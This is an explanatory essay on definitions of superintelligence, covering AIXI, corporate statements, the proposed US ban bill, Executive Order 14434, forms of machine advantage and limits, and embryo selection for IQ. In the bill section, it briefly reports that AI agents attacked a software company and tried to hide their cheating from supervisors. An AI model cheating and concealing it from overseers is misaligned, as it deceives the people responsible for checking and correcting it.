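No computer can run AIXI, because it needs the complexity of every environment, meaning the length of the shortest program that can simulate that environment. Confirming that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one. Some of those run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify which ones do. The Legg-Hutter score is incomputable for the same reason. Programmers can write algorithms that approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains in intelligence.

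AIXI also cannot model itself as part of its surroundings or recognise another agent of its own kind, because it considers only computable worlds, and none of these can contain an incomputable agent. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2025 extension of the theory that addresses both problems by letting the agent reason about worlds that contain other universal agents.

AIXI is also guaranteed the highest score only when the score uses the same reference machine as AIXI does. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI can score close to the minimum when the score uses a different one. Any system that engineers could build would score lower than AIXI on AIXI's own reference machine, and nobody can compute by how much.

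## What does the word mean in company statements, campaigns and law?

Between 2023 and 2026, the word "superintelligence" spread from research papers into company strategies, a proposed criminal law and a presidential order. It served different purposes in these documents. A lawmaker who wants to ban superintelligence has to define it clearly enough for a court to recognise it, while a company that hopes to build it can define it later.

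### Company statements

The company statement closest to a researcher's definition comes from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In *Governance of Superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then among the company's leaders, used the word for future AI systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations of 2023.

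This is a rough capability threshold. It gives a range of tasks and a group of people to outperform, but not how far beyond AGI a machine must be to count as "dramatically" more capable. The gap matters because the three men wanted an international authority, similar to the one that inspects nuclear facilities, to oversee every project above a certain level of capability or computing power, with projects below it exempt. They did not say where that level should be.

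In 2024, Sutskever left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Their launch statement describes a company with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". The word therefore names both the company's aim and a product it might one day sell. The founders said that superintelligence was within reach but did not define it, so an investor cannot use their statement to judge whether the company has succeeded.

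Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* (2025) that he wanted everyone to have a superintelligence that knows them deeply and helps them achieve their goals. He said that others in the industry instead wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work. He expected people to use personal superintelligence through devices such as glasses that can see and hear what the wearer sees and hears.

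Zuckerberg was describing a product. Most of his description is about the machine's relationship with its owner, and an assistant of ordinary human ability could fit much of it if it knew the owner's habits, friends and diary. He presumably had something more capable in mind, because he also said that Meta's systems had begun to improve themselves, though slowly. But he didn't say how capable an assistant must be to count as a superintelligence.

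Microsoft's version of superintelligence is mainly a goal. In a 2025 essay, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the company's AI division, used "humanist superintelligence" to mean very advanced AI that always serves people. He wanted such systems to have limited autonomy and to focus on particular problems, such as medicine and clean energy. His "medical superintelligence" would diagnose the full range of illnesses as well as an expert.

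Suleyman limited the range of his systems partly for safety. But a system confined to medicine would not meet Bostrom's definition, and if it performed only at expert level, it might not be superhuman even in medicine.

### The 2025 Statement and the proposed ban

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the campaign group Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, sets a much higher standard. It concerns AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is close to Bostrom's definition, and "all humans" rules out a comparison with an average person. The wording doesn't specify whether the AI has to outperform people individually or working together.

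The signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for a prohibition on developing such a machine until there was "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". In March 2026 Sen. Bernie Sanders's office (2026) quoted their demand in a draft bill about data centres.

Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, went further that September with Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid superintelligence permanently, and it defines the word more broadly than the Statement does.

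The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their definition within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary released with their announcement on 3 September, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. An AGI matches human performance by definition, so this wording would have banned AGI too. The definition in their 23 September press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, no longer includes systems that only match human performance, because it describes an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains".

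The later wording still doesn't specify by how much the machine must exceed humans or, like Bostrom's 2014 definition, which humans it must exceed. A machine with modest skill at translating Finnish and reading X-rays would outperform average adults at both tasks, but not translators and radiologists. "Most domains" also depends on how one counts, since medicine could be one domain or fifty.

Under the second part of the definition, an AI also qualifies if it has sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. This part tests for danger, so a machine could meet it without being generally intelligent. For example, a program that could design a catastrophic virus but couldn't hold a conversation might qualify. Regulators would have to judge whether a machine had these capabilities, even though nobody would want it to demonstrate them.

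Neither part depends on whether people can control the machine, although the sponsors say they want to stop companies "building machines humans cannot control". Good's ultraintelligent machine would be illegal even if it were as docile as he hoped. The only product that Safe Superintelligence Inc. intends to sell would also be illegal. Microsoft's medical superintelligence would probably be lawful despite its name, because it would exceed people in one domain at most.

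Casar also drew attention to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Some current systems may already be able to deceive humans. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents attacked the software company Hugging Face and tried to hide their cheating from their supervisors. Deception may be dangerous in itself, but calling it a precursor assumes that it leads towards superintelligence, and an AI can deceive people without being anywhere near that level.

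The bill also contains a numerical trigger, which applies to a temporary pause on advanced AI but not to the permanent ban. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* puts the House version's trigger at 10^25 computing operations during training, where an operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. A data centre performing a billion billion operations per second would reach the trigger in about 116 days. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the figure every year.

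Computing power is much easier to check than intelligence. An inspector can estimate it before training starts from the number of chips and the length of the run. However, it measures what goes into a system, and an inspector can learn little from it about what the system can do. The pause would not cover a superintelligence trained with less computing power, but the ban would.

During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune the systems it covers, or deploy any they had not yet released. The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had set the required safety rules. Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and offending companies would face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty". Because of these penalties, the vague definition is a practical problem. American courts can refuse to enforce a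 criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, and a developer might not know whether a model exceeds human performance across most domains until after training it.

Some employees of AI companies support the bill anyway. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that his group favoured "a more measured approach". Other critics fear that the United States would lose ground to its competitors.

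Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, a day later. The bills went to the Senate's commerce committee and the House's oversight committee, and neither had become law by early November. If they do not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, they will expire and the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

The sponsors of a ban would have somewhat better prospects in the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, though it is not yet clear what the party will do about AI. President Donald Trump has resisted calls for more oversight and could veto a ban. Overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted, so the sponsors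 would also need many Republicans.

### Executive Order 14434

Trump gave the word a far broader meaning in Executive Order 14434, signed on 29 September 2026. He directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in official letters, websites, reports and other documents that are not laws. Agencies don't have to change documents they have already issued.

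The order's full text, reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains that this covers any machine-based system that works towards objectives set by people and produces predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect a real or virtual environment. The definition does not require a system to match or surpass people, so film recommenders and spam filters meet it, as would Deep Blue in 1996, when it lost a match to Kasparov.

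Trump's main complaint was about the word "artificial". He told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September that it "makes it sound fake". A week later, MeriTalk quoted him as saying that the technology is "not artificial. It's very powerful." "Artificial" can mean fake, but it can also mean made by people, as in artificial light, which is real light. In "artificial intelligence" it refers to where the intelligence comes from, whereas "super" refers to how great it is. Replacing "artificial" with "super" therefore changes the meaning, and researchers can use both in "artificial superintelligence" without contradicting themselves.

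As a further reason, the order states that today's systems far exceed what scientists imagined when they named the field seventy years ago, and that they do "much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". The first claim compares the systems with old expectations rather than with human minds, and a machine could exceed the expectations of 1956 while still doing worse than people at most things.

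According to the Hindustan Times, the White House also had a political motive, which was to improve AI's reputation at a time when many Americans blamed the technology for higher electricity bills and lost jobs. In one poll, 71% of respondents preferred stricter limits on AI and 73% opposed a new data centre in their community.

The order has little immediate legal effect. The law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order changes no statute, imposes no duties on private parties and carries no penalty. But Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" that reflects the capabilities described in the order. Kratsios also had to assess whether this definition should modify, expand or replace the existing definition of AI.

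Only Congress could enact his proposal. A definition as broad as the present one would only rename the technology, while one limited to the most advanced systems could remove ordinary software from laws that now cover it. Neither definition would be likely to resemble Bostrom's, because the order praises systems for amplifying human ingenuity and never requires them to surpass people at anything.

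The 60 days ended on 28 November 2026. News coverage from around that date gives no sign that Kratsios had submitted or published a definition. He may have submitted one privately, since the order does not require the White House to release it.

Trump tried that day to extend the term to companies. In a social media post quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*, he complained that a Fox News host kept saying "artificial" and announced that Paul Atkins, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), would "soon be making that term mandatory". According to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), the SEC, which regulates companies that sell shares to the public, could issue guidance or question companies about the wording of their filings. A binding rule would probably require a formal process with a cost-benefit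 analysis, and companies could challenge it in court as compelled speech. Neither the White House nor the SEC immediately explained what the agency planned to do.

### Who adopted the term, and who objected

Some business leaders now use Trump's term. Zuckerberg and Elon Musk said "super intelligence" instead of "AI" on their companies' third-quarter earnings calls, while the chief executives of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet kept to "AI", according to a CNBC report cited in the Tom's Guide article *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*. Musk also corrected himself to "SI" at a White House event.

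The leaders of six companies, including Alphabet's subsidiary Google, signed a voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" on the day of the order. Their signatures are weak evidence that they accept the name, because Alphabet's chief executive continued to say "AI" afterward.

Microsoft calls what it sells now AI and what it hopes to build humanist superintelligence, so it can still distinguish the two. That is harder for Zuckerberg, who in 2025 used "superintelligence" for something Meta had yet to develop. If the word also covers Meta's existing software, he will need another name for the goal.

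In *'Super Intelligence'*, Croxton (2026) tells readers of Defense One that the president's choice of term rebrands AI "with an existing term of art". The older meaning is still in use, so listeners have to work out from context which one an official intends. If Congress passed the Sanders-Casar bill, the executive branch would have to enforce a ban on artificial superintelligence while calling every AI system super intelligence. The bill's definition would apply in court, but a press release about the ban could be very confusing.

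Tom's Guide cautions that ordinary users who hear a chatbot called a superintelligence may assume it knows better than they do and check its answers less carefully. Mondaq points out that state laws, contracts and international standards still refer to "artificial intelligence", and that companies could face inconsistent rules if the definitions diverge.

The prospect of making the new term compulsory drew the angriest replies. In October Trump had already written that the White House considers anyone who uses the old term to be "THE ENEMY". According to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat*, Billy Binion, a reporter for the magazine *Reason*, responded to Trump's post about the SEC by comparing him with the progressives Trump accuses of policing language. Adam Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman, said he would "immediately disregard"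 anything said by a person who backed the phrase.

### Classifying the chatbot on America.gov

On the day he signed the order, Trump also launched America.gov, a website where people can ask a chatbot questions about government services in plain language. The chatbot runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The White House has used its new term to describe it, but whether it is a superintelligence depends on whose definition one uses.

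| Usage | What the word requires | Does the chatbot qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's leaders, 2023 | far more capable than AGI | no, on present evidence |
| Safe Superintelligence Inc., 2024 | no stated threshold | impossible to tell |
| Zuckerberg, 2025 | knows its owner deeply and helps with the owner's goals | no, since it serves the general public |
| Suleyman, 2025 | very advanced, limited, and in people's service | perhaps, if it is advanced enough |
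| The 2025 Statement | significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | no, on present evidence |
| Sanders and Casar, 3 September 2026 | matches humans across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be made to | arguably yes |
| Sanders and Casar, 23 September 2026 | exceeds humans across most domains, or could disempower humanity | depends on which humans |
| Executive Order 14434 | makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives | yes |

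The two versions of the bill are the hardest to apply. A chatbot that only answers questions about passports and Medicare does not match people across a broad range of tasks. But the models behind it, Gemini and Grok, are general-purpose, and a developer could easily remove the restriction to government services. Under the sponsors' first wording, the site would therefore have been judged by those models. Under the second, a prosecutor could point out that the models can answer more questions about law, medicine and foreign languages than almost any adult, and the defence could reply that a good lawyer, doctor or translator still does the job better.

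## In what ways could a machine exceed a human mind?

Most definitions of superintelligence specify results and leave open how a machine would achieve them. A machine that outperformed every human lawyer might read faster, consult ten thousand copies of itself, or think of arguments that no lawyer would. These advantages suit different kinds of work and have different limits.

### Weak and strong superintelligence

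Transhumanist writers soon adopted Vinge's distinction between a mind that is merely faster and one that thinks differently. In *FAQ*, a mailing-list post, Bostrom (1998) used "weak superintelligence" for a human-like brain running at an accelerated speed. A brain running a thousand times faster could have a thousand times as many thoughts in the same time, and the world would seem to it to have slowed down by the same factor. A "strong superintelligence" would also think better. Bostrom illustrated the difference, as Vinge had, with a sped-up dog's brain.

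Weak superintelligence is easier to foresee than strong superintelligence, because faster computers might be enough to produce it. In his other 1998 paper, Bostrom argued that once a machine had reached the human level, engineers could move it to better hardware. If processor speed doubled every 18 months, as he assumed, the machine would think about a thousand times faster after 15 years. In a 2005 postscript he applied the idea to whole-brain emulation, the computer simulation of a particular brain. An emulation on a fast computer would at first be weakly superintelligent, and people might then improve its design until it became strongly superintelligent.

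Bostrom warned that the line between faster thinking and better thinking might not be clear-cut. A fast machine can consider far more options than a slow one, and the result may look like better thinking. For example, a chess computer that examines enough positions can find a sacrifice that spectators would attribute to insight.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In his 2014 book, Bostrom divided superintelligence into three forms. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but at least hundreds of times faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". These two correspond roughly to the weak and strong kinds. He added collective superintelligence, a system of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains.

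*Superintelligence 5*, a post for the online study group on the book, compares the forms to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, and baking better cakes.

A mind running at 10,000 times human speed could do four years of work on a doctoral thesis in about three and a half hours. At a million times human speed, it could fit a thousand years of thought into a working day. Bostrom imagined that at the lower speed, a dropped teacup would seem to take several hours to reach the floor. That is too long for a fall of one metre, which lasts about 0.45 seconds and would seem like 75 minutes. Such a mind would probably prefer to work with software and other fast minds, because people and objects would seem so slow to respond.

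Collectives do best at work that people can divide into parts and check separately. Bostrom's examples include running a hamburger chain, where each restaurant can operate independently. To show how large a collective superintelligence might have to be, he imagined a planet called MegaEarth, with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is as gifted as Newton or Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 such people alive at once.

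A reader who commented on *Superintelligence 5* objected that the number of geniuses has not kept pace with population. Europe produced Newton when it had fewer than 200 million people, around 1700, but today's far greater number of trained composers has not included a thousand as good as Mozart. The reader claimed to have found that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of at least a thousand between 1800 and 2000, and blamed poor organisation, saying that scientists can't keep up with most of what their colleagues produce. Other readers replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One, who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said that each publishable experiment had to be much harder than the last.

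Nobody in the discussion had evidence to decide between these explanations, which have different consequences for machines. If the problem is organisation, a collective that communicated better than people do could avoid it. If easy discoveries run out, MegaEarth would use them up sooner than we will.

The post argues that a speed superintelligence can match or outperform a comparable collective at any task, because one fast mind does not have to divide the work or explain it to colleagues. A person who worked ten times faster could find a fact on the internet in about a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching together would be only a little quicker than one. The post acknowledges that groups gain from members who know different things, but adds that a single fast mind could try different approaches one after another.

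Quality is the hardest form to describe, because nobody has met a mind that is clearly better than the best human ones. Bostrom therefore looked at minds that lack some ability most humans have. Elephants and whales probably have brains with more computing power than ours, but they cannot plan far ahead or use complex language. People with congenital amusia cannot recognise simple tunes, although most of their other abilities are normal, so general brainpower does not seem to be enough for music. There might be other specialised abilities that no human has. For example, a mind that did engineering as effortlessly as we see might recognise at a glance why a bridge would fail.

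If qualitatively better thought is possible, some problems may be beyond any number of ordinary minds. Bostrom suspected that these problems, perhaps including some in philosophy, would be impossible to split into steps that can be checked separately. He still thought the three forms of superintelligence could eventually achieve the same things, because each could develop the technology to create the others.

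### The speed of neurons and processors

The case for speed superintelligence usually begins with hardware. Bostrom's book compares neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second (200 Hz), with a processor that runs at two billion cycles a second (2 GHz), a ratio of ten million to one. Nerve signals travel at up to 120 metres per second, while computer parts can exchange signals at the speed of light, 2.5 million times faster.

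This does not mean that a computer could think ten million times faster than a person. A processor may perform only one simple operation per tick, whereas billions of neurons work at the same time, each with thousands of connections. In 1998, Bostrom used the number of neurons, their connections and their average firing rate to estimate that the brain performs up to about 10^17 operations per second. At that upper figure, a 2 GHz processor performing one operation per tick would need about a year and a half to match one second of the brain's work.

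That comparison understates the processor's speed, because modern chips perform many operations per tick. The estimate for the brain may also be too high. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated 10^14 from the computing needed to replace part of the retina. His figure would reduce the year and a half to about 14 hours. Engineers can also use many processors at once, but must then divide the work among them.

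A high clock speed helps most with long chains of steps in which each step depends on the one before. Neurons are so slow that anything a person does in under a second can involve at most about a hundred steps in sequence, which is one reason calculators are so much faster than people at long division. Speed matters less for recognising a face, because many neurons can work on it at the same time. Even a fast processor can't think without a program that enables it to.

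Faster signals also allow a larger mind. For a signal to cross a brain and return within a hundredth of a second, the brain's most distant parts can be at most 60 centimetres apart. Human brains are much smaller than that, mainly because of skull size and the energy brain tissue consumes. In a computer that sent signals as light, the parts could be 1,500 kilometres apart.

But a machine cannot take full advantage of both its speed and its potential size. Light takes five thousandths of a second to travel 1,500 kilometres, which would seem like 50 seconds to a mind running 10,000 times faster than ours. At a million times our speed, the delay on a phone call to the other side of the world would feel as long as the flight there. Very fast minds that had to work together might therefore need to be in the same building.

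### When thinking is not the bottleneck

Speed also helps less when a project has to wait for something other than thought. Suppose a ten-year research project consists of nine years of thinking and one year of experiments that nobody can speed up. A mind that thinks 10,000 times faster could finish the thinking in about eight hours. The experiments would still take a year, so the whole project would be only about ten times faster.

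Computer engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law. The overall speed-up is

1/(p + (1−p)/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that cannot be shortened, and s is how many times faster the rest becomes. In the example, p is 0.1 and s is 10,000, so the sum in the brackets is 0.10009 and the speed-up is 9.99. However large s is, the speed-up cannot exceed 10.

| Share of time spent waiting | Speed-up if thought is 10 times faster | Speed-up if thought is 10,000 times faster |
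|---|---|---|
| half | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| a tenth | 5.3 | 9.99 |
| a hundredth | 9.2 | 99 |
| none | 10 | 10,000 |

When a tenth of a project's time is spent waiting, thinking ten times faster already achieves more than half of the possible speedup. Under the DeepMind standard described earlier, an ASI should finish a task perhaps ten times sooner than a large group of experts, but faster thought alone could not quite achieve that on a project like the one in the example.

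The formula assumes that the same experiments are still necessary and that researchers do no thinking while the experiments run. A cleverer researcher might need fewer experiments, run several at once, or replace some with computer simulations. Genewein and colleagues note that simulation works only if it is precise enough, and that this precision is difficult to achieve for the weather, living organisms, economies and societies. A trial of whether a drug prevents dementia over ten years takes ten years unless someone finds an earlier sign that reliably predicts the result.

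### What digital minds could do that brains cannot

In their 2026 report, Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow with more computing power. They do not separate the advantages that have a human counterpart from those that don't, though the two kinds differ considerably.

| Advantage | What it allows | Closest human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
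| Faster input and output | taking in several books in seconds | reading and speaking |
| Faster internal processing | more steps of thought, or more lines of thought at once | ordinary thinking |
| Larger working memory and more memorisation | keeping far more material in use, and storing large parts of the internet | memory, helped by notes |
| Change of hardware | moving to a better computer, perhaps while running | none |
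| Exact copying | duplicating a system with everything it has learned | identical twins, who share genes but not memories |
| Shared experience | one system learning from what another went through | teaching and writing, which lose much of the detail |

The first three are differences of degree. People can hold only about four or five items in working memory, which is why most of us need paper to multiply two large numbers. Paper probably makes up for only part of this limit, because someone who has to look up each fact may miss a connection between facts on different pages. Bostrom suggests in his book that a mind with a larger working memory might grasp intuitively what we have to work out laboriously.

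A machine mind could be moved to new hardware, whereas nobody can move a human mind out of an ageing brain. It could also be copied exactly, memories included, which has no biological counterpart. Training a surgeon takes over a decade, and the next surgeon has to start from the beginning. A hospital with one machine surgeon could copy it overnight and store the copies until they were needed.

People can share experience only by describing or demonstrating it. Identical AI systems can also exchange the adjustments that learning makes to their internal settings, so each benefits from what the others practised. This works less well between systems with different designs. Genewein and colleagues also caution that studying a record of someone else's decisions may not be enough to learn how to make good ones. For example, a machine might study a thousand hours of driving and still not know what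 would have happened if the driver had braked later.

Bostrom's book adds two more advantages: software is easier to alter and test than a brain, and copies that share a goal might avoid much of the rivalry and concealment found in human organisations.

Machines do not have the advantage in every respect. Genewein and colleagues say that analogue computation, which uses continuous quantities instead of digits, could in principle use less energy than digital computation. They also report Neil Lawrence's argument that our slow communication is partly a benefit, because it forces us to summarise the world in broad concepts, whereas a machine that can transmit everything might never learn to do so. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human writing seems to pass on many of our concepts to machines, but they do not consider the question settled.

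### Limits on any superintelligence

However large these advantages become, an ASI would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. Genewein and colleagues group the limits under six headings.

The first is fundamental physics. No signal can travel faster than light, and a given space and quantity of energy can hold only a limited amount of information. Physics also limits the speed of computation and sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. These limits are far above the human level. At room temperature, a machine using 20 watts, about as much as a brain, could in theory erase about 7 × 10^21 bits per second, which is 70,000 times Bostrom's higher estimate of what the brain does.

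The second limit is the time that real-world processes take, as with the drug trial. The third is physical manipulation. Building things takes time, energy and materials, and some logically possible arrangements of matter are physically impossible. An ASI might design a better power station in a minute, but someone or something would still have to build it.

Missing information would also limit what a machine could do. Measurements are never perfectly precise, and in a system such as the weather, small errors grow until the forecast is useless. A machine that reasoned better than people could learn more from the same evidence, but it would still lack any evidence that nobody had collected.

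The fifth limit comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. A delivery driver with 60 stops can choose among about 7 × 10^79 routes. If a computer could barely check them all, one a million times faster could handle only three more stops. In practice, good methods find excellent routes without checking most of them, so this kind of limit often matters less than it seems.

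The last limit is logical. Turing proved that no general procedure can determine which programs run forever, and his proof applies to every computer, however intelligent. Kurt Gödel similarly proved that some statements about numbers can be neither proved nor refuted within any given consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic.

Together these limits rule out perfect knowledge and unlimited power, but Genewein and colleagues admit that we can learn little from them about particular feats. Nobody can yet deduce from these limits whether an ASI could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate.

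### Is a company already a superintelligence?

In 1998, Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community from his definition of superintelligence because they are not intellects and do worse than a single brain in many fields. His 2014 category of collective superintelligence removes the first reason, because a collective can be loosely organised. MegaEarth qualifies even though its inhabitants, like us, do not form a single mind. Bostrom thought such a collective might become one mind if its members were closely enough connected, and it could then be a quality superintelligence.

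For Bostrom, a collective superintelligence must vastly outperform every current cognitive system. He counts companies, countries and even humanity as a whole among these systems, so no existing organisation can qualify. Whether a group qualifies therefore depends on the date of the comparison, which he fixed in the early twenty-first century. The human population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, the epoch of the ice ages, and he allowed that by the standards of that time we might already be close to a superintelligence.

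This makes the threshold higher for a collective than for a fast mind, which only has to outpace a human being. An emulation that runs 10,000 times faster than a person and a company of 10,000 employees, each as capable as that person, could both put 10,000 years of thought into a problem in one year, but only the emulation counts as a superintelligence. The distinction is partly justified, because the emulation doesn't have to coordinate with anyone and can follow a long argument that the employees could not divide among themselves. On work that divides easily, the company might achieve just as much.

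Bostrom's second reason from 1998 still applies if the comparison is with the best individuals. Even if we assume a company can do whatever its best employee can, it only equals that person at tasks where extra people do not help, such as writing a sonnet, whereas a superintelligence has to do much better.

Organisations can also be slow. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from the retailer Target. An employee can react as quickly as anyone else, but the company contributes only the procedures and staffing it decided on months or years earlier.

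Genewein and colleagues use the word more broadly, calling human organisations superintelligent because a research institution can solve problems that no single scholar could. But their definition of ASI requires a machine to outperform large organisations.

A company of AGIs might avoid some of the weaknesses of human companies. Its chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, which would reduce the need for layers of managers. But human groups benefit from their members' different knowledge and skills, and Genewein and colleagues leave open how much a group of nearly identical systems would gain beyond getting more work done at once. Copies of one program would probably tend to make the same mistakes.

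In his book, Bostrom distinguishes collective superintelligence from wisdom. He imagined an organisation that could run almost any business and invent almost any technology, but collapsed because it neglected a risk to its own survival. He would still call it a collective superintelligence, though it might not have met his 1998 definition of superintelligence, which included "general wisdom".

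## Could an enhanced human being become superintelligent?

An enhanced human being could in principle meet Bostrom's definitions, and Vinge expected enhancing people to be an easier route to superintelligence than building an artificial mind. Cognitive enhancement means raising a person's mental ability by genetic, medical or technical methods, with proposals ranging from pills to brain implants. Researchers usually state the expected gains in IQ points. An IQ score can't prove that someone is superintelligent, but a person who shares a score with thousands of others is unlikely to be far beyond the best human minds.

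### Drugs and nutrition

Pills would be the easiest method and probably the weakest. *SRG 4*, another post for the online study group on Bostrom's book, reports that Bostrom thought nootropics, drugs and supplements that are supposed to improve thinking, were "probably not very" promising. It adds that Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher interested in them, would not be surprised if the supplement creatine gave ordinary people three extra IQ points. This is a guess, and three points would move an average person only from the 50th percentile to the 58th.

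Stimulants such as caffeine mainly help people use the ability they already have, for example by keeping a tired student awake. Evolution gives a general reason to doubt that a pill could do much more. If a small chemical change made people far cleverer without any drawback, it would probably have evolved already. The argument is weaker where the drawback no longer matters. A brain that burned more energy might have been dangerous in a famine, but most people in rich countries could easily eat enough to support one.

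Better nutrition has raised intelligence, mostly by correcting deficiencies in nutrients such as iodine. It may also have contributed to the Flynn effect, a rise in average test scores of about three IQ points a decade during much of the twentieth century. Eight decades at that rate would add 24 points. If all of that reflected higher intelligence, an average person at the end would be more intelligent than about 95% of people at the start. Today's average person is not superintelligent, so a gain of that size is far too small.

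### Choosing among embryos

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos. A clinic can take a few cells from each one, read their DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which is a count of the genetic variants linked to a trait, weighted by the strength of each link. If the trait is intelligence, the parents can choose the embryo with the highest score to implant.

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated how much this could achieve. They assumed that the genetic potential of one couple's embryos varies with a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points, half that of the whole population, and simulated 10 million couples. Their results match a simple formula for the expected gain over an embryo chosen at random:

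gain = 7.5 × r × e(n)

Here n is the number of embryos, and e(n) is how many standard deviations above the average the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies. The value of e(n) is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for 10, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The accuracy of the predictor, r, is the square root of the share of the embryos' genetic variance that it explains. A predictor that explains a tenth of the variance has an r of 0.32, so the gain is about two thirds smaller than with a perfect predictor, which has an r of 1.

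| Embryos | Gain with a perfect predictor | Gain with a predictor that explains a tenth of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 11.5 points | 3.6 points |
| 100 | 18.8 points | 5.9 points |
| 1,000 | 24.3 points | 7.7 points |

*Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post on the paper, compares the gain of 11.5 points to the difference between a clerical and a professional job. Adding more embryos brings diminishing returns. The tenth embryo has a one in ten chance of being the best so far, while the thousandth has a one in a thousand chance and, if it is the best, will probably beat the previous best by less. Going from 10 embryos to 1,000 therefore only about doubles the gain.

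Even the largest gain in the table leaves the child well within the present human range. If a couple's embryos averaged 100, the best of 1,000 would have an expected IQ of about 124, which roughly one person in 19 exceeds. If a very gifted couple's embryos averaged 145, the best would have an expected IQ of about 169. If IQ follows a bell curve, about 15,000 people alive today score at least that high.

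### What present predictors can do

Real predictors are far from perfect. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) tested one with genetic data from 919 young Greek men. They paired the men at random, simulated embryos for each pair, and scored the embryos with the best predictor then available, which explained 4.3% of the variance in IQ. The top scorer out of 10 embryos gained about three IQ points over the average, and the top scorer out of five, a typical number for one round of IVF, gained about 2.5.

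This result fits Shulman and Bostrom's arithmetic. One would expect a spread of 7.5 points among embryos if genes accounted for half of the variance in IQ. In that case, 4.3% of the total variance is 8.6% of the genetic variance, and the formula gives a gain of 3.4 points from 10 embryos.

Karavani and colleagues calculate that 1,000 embryos would give only 1.7 times the gain of 10, but that figure comes from an approximation. The values of e(n) above give 2.1 times.

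They also stress that the result would be uncertain for any one child. Suppose a future predictor explained 15% of the variance and, together with the parents' own scores, captured the full genetic contribution. If average parents chose the best of 10 embryos, they could expect a child with an IQ of about 106, but the 95% range would be 88 to 125. About a quarter of these children would score below the population average.

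In practice, not every embryo survives freezing or implants successfully. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an online analysis based on data from 2016 and 2017, modelled these losses in two groups of real patients and found expected gains of only 0.39 and 0.68 points. *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening* adds that the accuracy of polygenic scores varies across populations and environments, so a couple may get less than the advertised gain.

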